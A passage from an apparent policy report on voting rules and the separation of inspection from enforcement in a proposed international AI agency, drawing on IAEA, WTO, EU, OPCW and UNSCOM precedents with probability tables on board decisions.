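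### What research finds about membership and voting

Forethought's rough summary of several comparative studies took about 20 hours and drew much of its information from conversations with language models, so its figures are a starting point. Across 266 international organisations after the Second World War, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. Blake and Payton studied about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found that smaller and security-related bodies were more likely to require unanimity. How democratic the founders were made no significant difference to the choice of rule. The rules that governments agreed to are weak evidence of what would prevent abuse.

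Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) studied how people who work at international organisations judge them. Respondents saw regional organisations as more legitimate than global ones, and gave higher ratings where outside groups had access and diplomats deliberated before deciding. They also thought regional bodies solved problems better and bodies with consensus rules solved them worse. Forethought's summary does not list weighted voting among the influences on legitimacy. These judgements came from insiders, and a government might judge an agency differently if the agency had just ordered it to stop a project.

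Zamora, a legal scholar, argued in 1980 that organisations with weighted votes were the most efficient and the least democratic but, surprisingly, also the most consensual. He attributed the consensus to narrow tasks that threatened no individual member, objective criteria and capable staff. An AI agency could hire capable staff, but its orders would threaten individual members, and experts still disagree about when a model is dangerous.

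### Whether a balanced board prevents bias

The case for a balanced board is that a group wishing to misuse the agency must persuade members with different interests. This is persuasive if members judge each case separately, but much weaker if they vote in blocs.

Suppose each member of a 15-member board has a 30 per cent chance of supporting an unfair order. If the members decide independently, the chance that at least eight support it is about 5 per cent. If they instead vote in three blocs of five, and each bloc independently has a 30 per cent chance of supporting the order, it passes whenever at least two blocs support it. That happens about 22 per cent of the time, so the board protects the accused state no better than a board of three independent members would.

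The IAEA's history gives some support to this worry. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies, and wanted to divide the board equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. In 1970 the members considered rival plans for a larger board. Twenty of the 25 board members backed the Western-supported plan, and only the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary spoke for the Soviet plan. But several developing countries had their own reasons to support the winning plan, and governments may be more partisan about their own seats than about an inspector's report. These disputes are better evidence that a regionally balanced board can still have a lopsided political majority than that the IAEA's inspection decisions were biased.

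An AI agency could guard against abuse by ensuring that neither the United States' allies nor China's had a majority on its board. The unaligned members would then decide close cases, so their independence would matter more than their region. A country that relied on American chips or Chinese loans might not be independent.

States without seats object that they must obey decisions they had no part in making. Mayhew counts 12 IAEA members that belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election to the board. Kazakhstan spent more than three decades trying to join a group, and succeeded only after it threatened to contest the Philippines' expected seat in 2025. Even eligible states may wait a long time. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average between terms.

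States could wait longer for a seat on the ISIA's board. If 180 states joined and the 175 without permanent seats took equal turns, with five joining the board each year, each would serve one term every 35 years. More seats would shorten the wait, but the United States warned in 1987 that a larger IAEA board would have more trouble reaching consensus and rely more on bargaining between political groups. In 1988, the IAEA took the smaller step of opening two of the board's committees to all members. This let states without a board seat follow and join discussions, but gave them no vote on the board.

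## How many votes a decision should need

Treaty drafters must decide how many board members have to agree before the board can act. Posner and Sykes (2014), whose work Forethought summarises, describe the trade-off for international organisations in general. Requiring a larger share of votes makes decisions harder to reach, but fewer states can be outvoted.

Drafters can choose among several rules:

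- Under a *simple majority*, a proposal passes with more than half of the votes.
- A *supermajority* is a required share above one half, such as two thirds.
- Under *consensus*, a proposal passes if no member formally objects. This is a little easier than unanimity, which needs every member's vote in favour, because a doubtful member can stay silent.
- Under *reverse consensus*, a proposal passes unless every member agrees to reject it.
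- A *veto* lets one particular member defeat a proposal alone, however the others vote.

A blocking minority is the smallest group able to stop a decision. If a board has *n* members and a proposal needs *k* of their votes, the blocking minority is

*n* − *k* + 1.

On a board of 15, eight members can stop a proposal that needs eight votes, six can stop one that needs ten, and a single member can stop one that needs all 15.

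Early international organisations required unanimity because governments believed that nobody could bind a sovereign state against its will. According to Forethought, technical unions began to use majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Their powers were narrow, and the experts who ran them accepted defeat more readily than diplomats did. An AI agency might also be run by experts, but it would have broader powers than those unions.

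### What a higher threshold changes

The example of a 15-member board can show what each extra vote buys. Suppose that every member has the same chance *p* of supporting an order and decides independently. The chance that at least *k* members support it is

Σ C(15, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ʲ, added up from *j* = *k* to *j* = 15,

where C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of 15. The table keeps the earlier 0.3 probability that a member backs an improper order and adds a probability of 0.8 for a proper one. The last two columns return to the three voting blocs of five.

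| Votes needed | Improper order passes | Proper order passes | Improper order passes, three blocs | Proper order passes, three blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0% | 99.6% | 21.6% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 93.9% | 21.6% | 89.6% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 64.8% | 2.7% | 51.2% |
| 15 | 1 in 70 million | 3.5% | 2.7% | 51.2% |

If the members are independent, a ten-vote rule seems to be a good trade-off. It blocks more than nine in ten of the improper orders that an eight-vote rule would let through, and it also blocks about 6 per cent of the proper ones. A unanimity rule blocks almost all orders, including 96 per cent of the proper ones.

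Whether raising the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If one proposal in ten is improper, moving from eight votes to ten is worthwhile only if an improper order does at least about 11 times as much damage as the loss of a needed one, because the eight-vote rule already stops 95 per cent of improper orders. If half of all proposals are improper, the figure falls to about 1.2. The case for a supermajority is therefore strongest where members expect frequent attempts at abuse. Going from ten votes to unanimity is much harder to justify. With one improper proposal in ten, an improper order would have to be more than 2,000 times as damaging as the loss of a needed one.

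Two blocs of five that vote together can cast ten votes, so raising the threshold from eight to ten does not restrain them. They would need a vote from the third bloc only if the threshold were eleven or more. Drafters who want a supermajority to restrain an alliance should therefore count the votes it could probably collect and set the threshold above that number. A round fraction such as two thirds may be slightly too low.

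The calculation also treats every member alike, although a state is unlikely to support an order against its own laboratory. If one member is certain to object and the other 14 behave as before, a proper order still gets at least ten votes 87 per cent of the time, but it never passes if the vote must be unanimous.

### Absent and abstaining members

These figures assume that everybody votes. Most treaties set a quorum, the number of members who must attend for a decision to be valid. Many also count only members *present and voting*, which leaves out absent and abstaining members. Both practices let a board make decisions when some members are away or undecided, but they can make the number of votes needed much lower than it looks.

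Article III of the ISIA draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets up the agency's organs. It sets the Executive Council's quorum at two thirds, or ten of the 15 members, and requires "a majority" to approve a challenge inspection. If that means a majority of those present, six states could send inspectors to a suspected site. But Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes regardless of attendance. A government whose inspection was approved by only six votes would have good reason to call it unlawful, and the draft provides no court to settle the dispute. Replacing "a majority" in Article III with "at least eight members" would remove the doubt.

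The draft is clearer and more permissive about changes to technical rules. Members must first seek consensus. If they fail within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. If ten members attended and seven abstained, a change could pass by two votes to one. The nuclear test-ban treaty, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, sets the same 24-hour delay for its conference of member states but then requires two thirds of those present and voting.

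Random absences would do little harm. If ten members attend by chance and each backs an improper order with probability 0.3, the chance that at least six back it is 4.7 per cent, almost the same as the chance of at least eight votes on the full board of 15. Selective absences would be more dangerous. If an order's supporters could arrange for five opponents to miss the meeting, the order would pass whenever at least six of the 15 members supported it, which happens about 28 per cent of the time. An urgent meeting called on a day's notice, before some delegates had instructions from their capitals, might have a similar effect.

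A quorum can also let a minority block decisions. If six members of the ISIA board stayed away, the remaining nine could not decide anything. Those six would need two more votes to defeat an ordinary proposal in a meeting, but they could block it by not attending. The five permanent members would need only one other member to do this, which gives them an informal collective veto that the draft otherwise denies them. The board could avoid this by meeting again after a few days with a lower quorum, but it would then also have to require a fixed number of votes in favour, or a small group could decide for everybody.

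### The IAEA's votes on Iran

The IAEA's board passes most decisions by a simple majority of members present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds. Forethought's overview notes that the budget and the choice of Director-General need a two-thirds majority. So the board needs a larger majority to approve its own spending than to declare that a state has broken its inspection agreement. The board has made such declarations under these rules, and an AI agency might face similar cases.

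On 12 June 2025 the board made such a declaration about Iran, with 19 votes for, three against and 11 abstentions, as UN Geneva (2025) reports. Two of the 35 members did not vote. Only 22 votes counted, so 12 would have been enough. The same votes would have produced different results under other rules:

| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 19 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those present and voting | 12 of 22 | Passes |
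| Two thirds of those present and voting | 15 of 22 | Passes |
| Majority of all members | 18 of 35 | Passes by one vote |
| Two thirds of all members | 24 of 35 | Fails by five votes |
| Consensus | No objection | Fails, with three objections |

The rule about abstentions therefore matters more here than whether the threshold is a half or two thirds. The resolution easily passes even a two-thirds threshold if abstentions don't count, but it barely has a majority if they do.

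Other votes on Iran show the same pattern. In September 2005, when the board first found Iran in non-compliance, 22 members voted for the resolution, one against and 12 abstained. In February 2006 it voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. If resolutions had needed the votes of two thirds of all members, the first would have failed and the second would still have passed.

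| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Two thirds of all members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | No |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | No |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | No |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | No |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | No |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | No, by one vote |

The IAEA board's 2024 resolution asked Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites (The Iran Primer, *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, 2024). In November 2025, after the American and Israeli strikes, the board demanded full compliance, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* gives the vote count. By June 2026 the board was asking Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026).

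Finding Iran in breach did not automatically send the case to the Security Council. That needed a separate resolution, which the board passed in September 2026, 15 months after the finding and with four more votes. Russia and China, which had backed the 2006 report, voted against the resolution, along with Niger. In a joint statement with Iran, they said it had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

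A vote count can show how much support the sponsors needed from outside their own alliances, though not whether they were right, which depends on the evidence about Iran's conduct. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the 19 states that voted for the June 2025 finding. Ten belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea are also military allies of the United States. If all the other supporters had abstained, those 13 states could still have won by 13 votes to three. Under a rule requiring 18 votes, they would have needed five more, and they had six, including Morocco and Colombia.

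This is a good reason to require a fixed number of votes in an AI agency. States that depend on both Washington and Beijing would often prefer to abstain, and a rule that ignores abstentions hands the decision to whichever side has more committed allies. With a fixed number, those allies must persuade some of the undecided states. The disadvantage is that abstaining then has the same effect as voting no, so a state trying to stay out of a quarrel could unintentionally help a violator. With a threshold of 24, abstentions would have repeatedly helped Iran in this way. That threshold can be met, however, as 30 of the 35 members voted to censure Iran in June 2022.

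### When one objection is enough

The WTO combined consensus with reverse consensus, and the combination failed in an unexpected way. Before 1995, a trade panel's report took effect only if members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Under the WTO's reverse consensus rule, members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it, which the winning government has no reason to do.

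Because rulings became almost automatic, governments created the Appellate Body to protect against bad ones. It had seven members, who served four-year terms that could be renewed once, and three of them heard each appeal. But governments filled its seats by ordinary consensus, so any one government could block an appointment.

The United States complained that the WTO's Appellate Body went beyond its authority, treated its earlier rulings as binding precedent and missed its 90-day deadline. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one member in 2016. The Trump administration blocked all new appointments from 2017, and the Biden administration continued to do so. Two of the last three terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one member, who could not hear a case alone. That member's term ended in November 2020.

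A government that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to a body with no members. The other governments cannot adopt the panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so the case stops. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the EU won a dispute over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. Losing governments have effectively regained the power to block rulings, which the 1995 reform had taken from them.

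Most WTO members want to restore the Appellate Body. By early 2025 a group of 130 had proposed more than 80 times to start filling its seats, and the United States had objected every time. The seats were still empty at the start of 2026. The WTO's founding agreement allows members to vote when consensus fails, but it specifically excludes decisions on disputes. In 2020 the EU, China and several other members set up a substitute system of arbitration, but it binds only the governments that join, and the United States has not joined.

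The veto was a poor way to restrain the court, because it did not correct any particular ruling and it removed the protection of appeal from every other member as well. An American official could still make a serious argument that the check worked properly, since a court that exceeded its powers has stopped doing so. A similar blockage could leave an AI agency without a head or an appeals panel while the rest of the treaty remained in force. Drafters could prevent this by letting officeholders stay until they are replaced, or by allowing a supermajority to fill a seat after six months without consensus.

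Consensus can also weaken an agreement before anyone formally objects. In November 2026, states met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on binding limits, but the meeting agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners said most countries supported work on a treaty and blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from those two countries. Neither account describes a formal veto. Formal vetoes are rare under consensus because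 drafters remove whatever a determined state will not accept.

Unanimity also becomes harder as the group grows. If each of 128 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28 per cent of the time. Real governments agree more often than this because few like to object alone, but those that object often have others on their side.

When consensus talks are deadlocked, a majority of states can negotiate elsewhere. Governments negotiated the bans on landmines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008 outside the consensus talks on conventional weapons. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. An AI agency created in the same way, without those countries, would have clear rules but no authority over many of the largest laboratories.

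### The EU's qualified majority

The EU's Council, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, uses a compromise between majority rule and consensus called a *qualified majority*. This normally requires at least 55 per cent of the states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must together represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Any four or more states that together have more than 35 per cent of the population can block a proposal. If the proposal does not come from the European Commission, the required share of states usually rises to 72 per cent, or 20 of 27.

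A law needs the support of enough states and enough of the population, so small states cannot outvote the large ones and a few large states cannot pass a law without small ones. Blocking a law takes at least four states, which stops the largest members from blocking everything by themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU's AI Act. They have nearly half of the EU's population but were one state short of a blocking minority. The states later compromised, and all 27 endorsed the law in February 2024. The voting rule was only one of several reasons for the compromise, since the three governments also had to deal with the European Parliament and the approaching end of its term.

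The rule has allowed the EU to act over strong objections. In September 2015 the Council voted to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, although Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary and Slovakia asked the EU's court to annul the decision and lost. But Hungary took in nobody under the scheme, and a new Polish government refused to carry out the plan, which its predecessor had supported. In 2020 the court ruled that Poland, Hungary and Czechia had broken EU law, but the scheme had already expired. Forethought's review lists high compliance as a strength of unanimity. This case suggests that states that lose a vote on something they consider vital may not obey, even in an organisation with a strong court.

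A blocking minority has also prevented laws that had considerable support. In June 2024 Belgium, then chairing the Council, withdrew a planned vote on rules that could have required messaging services to scan private messages for images of child abuse, because too few states backed them. Supporters thought the minority had obstructed a needed measure, while opponents thought it had protected everyone's privacy. People who disagree about a decision will usually disagree about whether the blocking minority used its power properly.

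The EU still requires unanimity on tax and most security questions, where governments are least willing to be outvoted. An AI agency would mainly deal with security, so its members might accept a double majority of states and population for technical standards but refuse it for orders to stop work. The population test would also cause trouble outside Europe. India and China together have about 35 per cent of the world's people and could block a decision, or come close, with two small partners, while the United States has about 4 per cent.

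### Letting an order stand unless members stop it

A voting threshold can apply to blocking an action as well as to approving one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all board members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The board has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection.

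Scher and colleagues write that they modelled their challenge inspections on this treaty, but both MIRI drafts reverse its default by requiring the board to approve an inspection. On the ISIA's 15-member board, the chemical weapons rule would require 12 votes to stop an inspection. Assuming the same probabilities as before, and that every member who does not support a request votes against it, proper inspections would almost always go ahead, but so would about 70 per cent of improper ones.

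It may be acceptable to let some unjustified inspections go ahead. They waste time and might expose secrets, but the host state can limit what inspectors see, and the visit ends. A pause order can leave an expensive data centre idle for months, so it makes sense to require a positive vote to keep one in force while letting inspections proceed by default. The Chemical Weapons Convention's default rule for challenge inspections has little practical record, however, because no state requested one in the treaty's first 28 years.

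The ISIA draft also protects inspected states by requiring both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit to approve the inspectors, and by allowing no country to receive more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But the board can change the limit by majority vote, so a majority that wanted to harass a rival could approve 20 inspections of it and then raise the limit to approve more. Changing a limit that is meant to restrain a majority should require more than a majority vote.

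### Two members with a veto each

The coalition draft makes consensus central to the agency. With two members, either could block a decision alone. If the United States and China each had an independent 30 per cent chance of supporting an improper order and an 80 per cent chance of supporting a proper one, the improper order would pass 9 per cent of the time and the proper one 64 per cent. A 15-member board that needed eight votes, and whose members had the same chances, would pass fewer improper orders and more proper ones, because a larger group can outvote more individual mistakes.

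The comparison understates how well the council protects Washington and Beijing, since each can veto any unfair order against itself. Other countries have less protection, because the two governments could trade consent, each approving the other's unfair orders.

The veto causes the most difficulty when the agency needs to stop a laboratory in one of the two countries. The technical body can order a pause, but each council member can veto its decisions, and the text makes no exception for pauses. The United States could therefore cancel a pause order against an American laboratory, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. A lawyer might argue that pauses are exempt because the pause clause does not mention the veto, while the clause on exemptions for safe activities does. But a government under pressure from its own companies would rely on the general rule.

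Under these rules, either country can prevent a monitored training run by withholding its inspectors' approval, but once the run is under way, either can keep it going by vetoing a pause. The agency therefore has less power to stop a run once there is evidence of how the model behaves than it had before the run began.

The same problem affects the council's other powers. It approves challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States and China can each refuse one on their own territory. A finding that a state has broken the agreement also appears to need consensus, so neither country could be found in violation without its own agreement. Appointing a Director-General and adopting a budget also need both votes. If relations broke down, either government could stop the technical body from getting a new head or any money, much as the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body.

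The two countries' separate verification programmes partly reduce the risk from a veto. A veto could stop a joint response but could not hide evidence the agency had already collected. The other country could then impose sanctions or take protective actions, for which the draft does not require the council's approval. However, the country that took those actions could block a finding against itself when the council later reviewed them.

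The deterrent may well work, since neither government would lightly risk an attack on its data centres. But it means the peaceful remedy is the easiest one to veto. A disagreement that a two-week pause might have settled could lead directly to threats between nuclear powers. This is a more serious weakness than slow decisions for an agency meant to reduce the danger of AI.

In a council of two, barring each state from voting on its own laboratories would leave its rival to decide alone. A better rule would let a pause order stand for a short period, perhaps 30 days, unless both members voted to cancel it. Neither country could then immediately block a pause on its own laboratory, and neither could use the technical body to stop the other's work indefinitely, since extending the pause would need both votes. The two governments might still refuse to give an international staff even 30 days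 of authority over their companies. Adding a few independent members to the council would let a state abstain from votes on its own laboratories without giving its rival control, but it would also remove the equal veto that makes the arrangement attractive to Washington and Beijing.

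## Keeping inspection separate from enforcement

Under the coalition draft, the same two governments would vote on inspections, findings and penalties. Most arms control treaties divide these jobs. One body collects evidence of a suspected breach, another decides whether the evidence proves it, and sometimes a third chooses the penalty. Inspectors who cannot impose penalties have less to gain from a false finding, because people with other interests will decide what follows, and an enforcer that must rely on somebody else's evidence cannot simply invent a breach to justify sanctions.

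Both arguments assume that the two bodies are independent. If the same states control both, the bodies will tend to agree, and the division protects nobody. Even when the bodies are independent, the division has a drawback. An inspectorate and an enforcement body that must both agree work like a two-member council in which each member has a veto, so they block more improper penalties than a single body would, but also more proper ones.

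### The IAEA's chain

The IAEA's statute and its inspection agreements divide the work into five steps:

1. Inspectors visit nuclear plants, check the accounts of nuclear material and take samples. They report a suspected breach to the Director-General.
2. The Director-General reports to the board on what the inspectors found and what the state has failed to explain.
3. The board decides whether these facts amount to non-compliance, after giving the state a chance to answer.
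4. The board calls on the state to correct the breach and makes a referral, which means that it passes the finding to the UN Security Council.
5. The Security Council decides whether to impose anything. It needs nine votes and no veto.

The agency's own penalties are mild. It can withdraw technical help, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend a state's rights as a member.

The process can stall at the board. The statute says the board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board has treated the timing as its own choice and twice waited months before referring Iran. The board can also decline to find non-compliance. In 2004 the Director-General reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance, partly because the quantities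 were small and South Korea was cooperating. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections at the time, later argued that the board should have reported the case. Leniency towards an American ally made it easier for Iran to say that the board applied its rules selectively.

More often, enforcement has stalled at the Security Council. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, partly because of American satellite photographs, and North Korea refused. The board reported the case to the Council in April 1993, but the Council, where China opposed sanctions, only called on North Korea to cooperate. A second report in February 2003 also led to no sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Council then imposed sanctions within a week. In 2011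 the board reported Syria over a building that had very likely been a secret reactor and that Israel had destroyed in 2007, but the Council took no action.

Even when the chain works, it is slow. The Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, 15 months after the board's first finding against it. A developer could finish a large AI training run well within that time, so an AI agency could not rely on referral alone to stop one.

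The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to prevent a veto from blocking sanctions by making their return the default. Any participant could complain to the Security Council, and the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China called this invalid. Because one government's complaint could be enough to restore sanctions, the procedure made enforcement quicker but also easier to abuse.

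Separate inspection did expose bad evidence before the Iraq war. The American and British governments said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA examined the documents behind the claim and told the Security Council in March 2003 that they were not authentic. The Council did not pass the resolution the two governments wanted, but they invaded without it two weeks after the IAEA's report. An independent inspectorate can deny a powerful state a UN endorsement, but it cannot stop the state from acting without one.

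### Iran's complaints of bias and leaks

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the board found Iran in breach. Iranian officials said the agency's report had relied on Israeli material and given Israel a pretext. Rafael Grossi, the Director-General, replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel had planned its attack long before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause it. But the inspectors' report had consequences that the inspectors had no power to impose under the statute.

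Some of the agency's leads did come from Israel. In 2018 the Israeli prime minister said publicly that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a nuclear storage site. Instead of adopting the claim, the agency sent inspectors to take samples there the next year. They found particles of processed uranium, which Iran never explained to their satisfaction. Such checks make it hard for a hostile state to plant a false finding. They protect less well against selective enforcement, because intelligence services choose whose secrets to reveal and rarely expose their allies.

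An AI agency would have more difficulty checking a tip than a nuclear agency does, because uranium particles are hard to fake but a government could doctor a server log or a chip sales record. Inspectors might have to rerun part of a suspected training job on the same machines before accepting such records.

Iran has also accused the agency of leaking. After assassins killed a scientist from an Iranian enrichment plant in January 2012, an Iranian diplomat suggested that they had used information from the IAEA's interviews. The agency denied having released the scientist's name. Nobody has publicly proved that a leak from the agency led to a killing, though a secret leak would leave little public evidence. The agency's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists within hours of going to the board, so Iran has some reason to doubt that its secrets are safe.

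### Stopping an abusive inspection

Even with a separate enforcer, a rival could harass a state by demanding inspections of its most secret laboratories, either to learn something useful or to disrupt the work. Treaties use two opposite rules to prevent this. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspection proceed unless members vote to stop it, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires members to approve it.

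Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars the requesting and inspected states from voting on whether to stop an inspection. If both have seats on the Executive Council, the 31 votes needed to stop it must come from the other 39 members, so nine supporters are enough for the inspection to go ahead. The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It must give access to the site, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can refuse an observer from the requesting state, but the final report will record the refusal.

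The convention also deters abuse through a review after each inspection. The council examines the final report and considers whether the requesting state misused its right. If it did, the council considers whether that state should pay some of the costs. Paying part of the bill is a mild penalty for a rich government that has learned something valuable from the inspection.

Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request. If the council finds the request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to ask for inspections or bar it from the council for a time. The voting threshold is demanding. The same share of the IAEA's board would be 21 votes, two more than the June 2025 finding against Iran received.

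| Agreement | Default | Votes needed | Time limit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspection proceeds | 31 of 41 to stop it | 12 hours | No requests by July 2025 |
| Test-ban treaty | Inspection does not proceed | 30 of 51 to approve it | 96 hours | None, as the treaty is not in force |
| Coalition draft | Inspection does not proceed | Both council members to approve it | None for the vote | Proposal only |

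There is little evidence about which default works better. States have never requested a challenge inspection or used the convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The council has therefore never had to decide whether a request was abusive. The test-ban treaty is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

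States have suspected each other of violations. Cuba, for instance, accused the United States of breaking the convention at its Guantanamo Bay base, but never asked for an inspection. Governments probably hold back because a request might reveal their intelligence sources, and because a visit that found nothing would help clear the accused. They may also fear that the accused would request an inspection in return.

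In 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. It also questions the choice of one target, a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had reported no breach after a visit in 2017. A challenge inspection can last up to 84 hours, so the delay would have been short unless Syria obstructed the team. The possibility that an inspection would remove the justification for an attack is a good reason to hold one, though it may also explain why nobody requested one.

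States have instead requested less formal missions. The OPCW lists operations in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and Britain, several of them at the invitation of the country where the poison appeared. These missions have given inspectors practice, but invited visits do not test whether inspectors can use a treaty to enter a state that wants to keep them out.

A state can also hinder inspectors without openly breaking a rule. By May 2025, 20 of the convention's 193 members had given the OPCW no usable answer about inspectors' visas, and 51 had not named the airports or border crossings where teams could enter. An AI agency with a 24-hour deadline would need visas and entry points arranged before it suspected a violation.

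### Refusing a named inspector

Many inspection agreements let a state reject individual inspectors, who may be spies or hostile to it. But a state that rejects enough inspectors can weaken the inspections. Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors in January 2007, after the first UN sanctions. In September 2023 it removed several more, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it had excluded about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. He accepted that Iran had a formal right to do this but called its use "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran said it was responding to political pressure from the United States and three European governments.

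The IAEA's usual agreements let the Director-General take a state's repeated refusals of inspectors to the board, which can object but cannot force the state to admit anyone. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's simpler rule, a state may reject inspectors on the general list, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection. This stops governments from delaying an inspection by objecting to inspectors. An AI treaty could also limit how many inspectors a state may reject each year.

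Inspectors' careers may also affect their independence. OPCW normally employs its inspectors for no more than seven years, which prevents a permanent staff from becoming too powerful. But inspectors who will soon need another job may hesitate to offend a government or company likely to hire them. OPCW complains that the rule makes it lose expertise, and in November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors. An AI agency would recruit from a small group of specialists, many of them from the laboratories it inspects.

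### Inspectors who name the culprit

Inspection is hard to keep separate from judgement when the members of the enforcing body cannot agree. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's work in 2017. The next year OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its own staff name those responsible, and a new Investigation and Identification Team later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks.

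Russia still objects to OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team. In *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation and Identification Team*, a March 2026 report by the Russian state news agency TASS, Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that naming culprits went beyond OPCW's mandate. He also complained that the team had not visited Kafr Zita, a Syrian town where it investigated a 2016 attack. TASS's *Russia warns of attempts to encroach on UN Security Council powers* reports that in November he told OPCW's annual conference that the team encroached on the Security Council's powers.

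An evidence-gathering body that names a culprit comes closer to acting as a judge, and a team that never visits a site has a weaker case. But Syria's former government had refused to deal with the team, so Russia's standard would have let the suspect prevent a finding. Russia had also used its veto to end the earlier arrangement under the Council. States that want to keep inspection separate from enforcement need an enforcer that can reach a decision, or they will keep asking the inspectors to do more.

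### UNSCOM and national intelligence

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows how inspectors can lose their independence without gaining any power to punish. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and remove Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. It had no intelligence service, and governments lent it most of its staff. Because Iraq hid weapons and documents, UNSCOM came to depend on foreign governments for satellite and spy-plane pictures, listening equipment and analysts. This help was useful, and UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

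Iraq had long called the inspectors spies. In January 1999 U.S. officials told reporters that American intelligence officers had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that U.S. agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and listened to Iraqi military communications without telling the commission's leaders. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as an inspector, also said Washington had used the operation for its own purposes. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, denied that it had spied for any country and said it accepted help only for disarmament.

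Reports and officials' admissions make it reasonably clear that the United States used the inspections to gather intelligence beyond UNSCOM's task. UNSCOM itself had also intercepted Iraqi communications to find hidden weapons, which was closer to its mandate. It is less clear how much UNSCOM's leaders knew about the American intelligence gathering, or whether the information helped choose targets when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. The bombing started a day after Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully, while the Council was still discussing his report. Iraq then kept weapons inspectors out for almost four years, so whatever intelligence was gained through the inspections, the world lost its main source of information about Iraq's weapons.

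In 1999 a panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that intelligence should flow only one way, from governments to inspectors. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December with a new commission whose staff were UN employees rather than officials on loan. A government can still secretly recruit an inspector under the one-way rule, but the rule makes passing on the agency's data a clear breach that nobody can present as normal cooperation.

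### The European Commission's combined role

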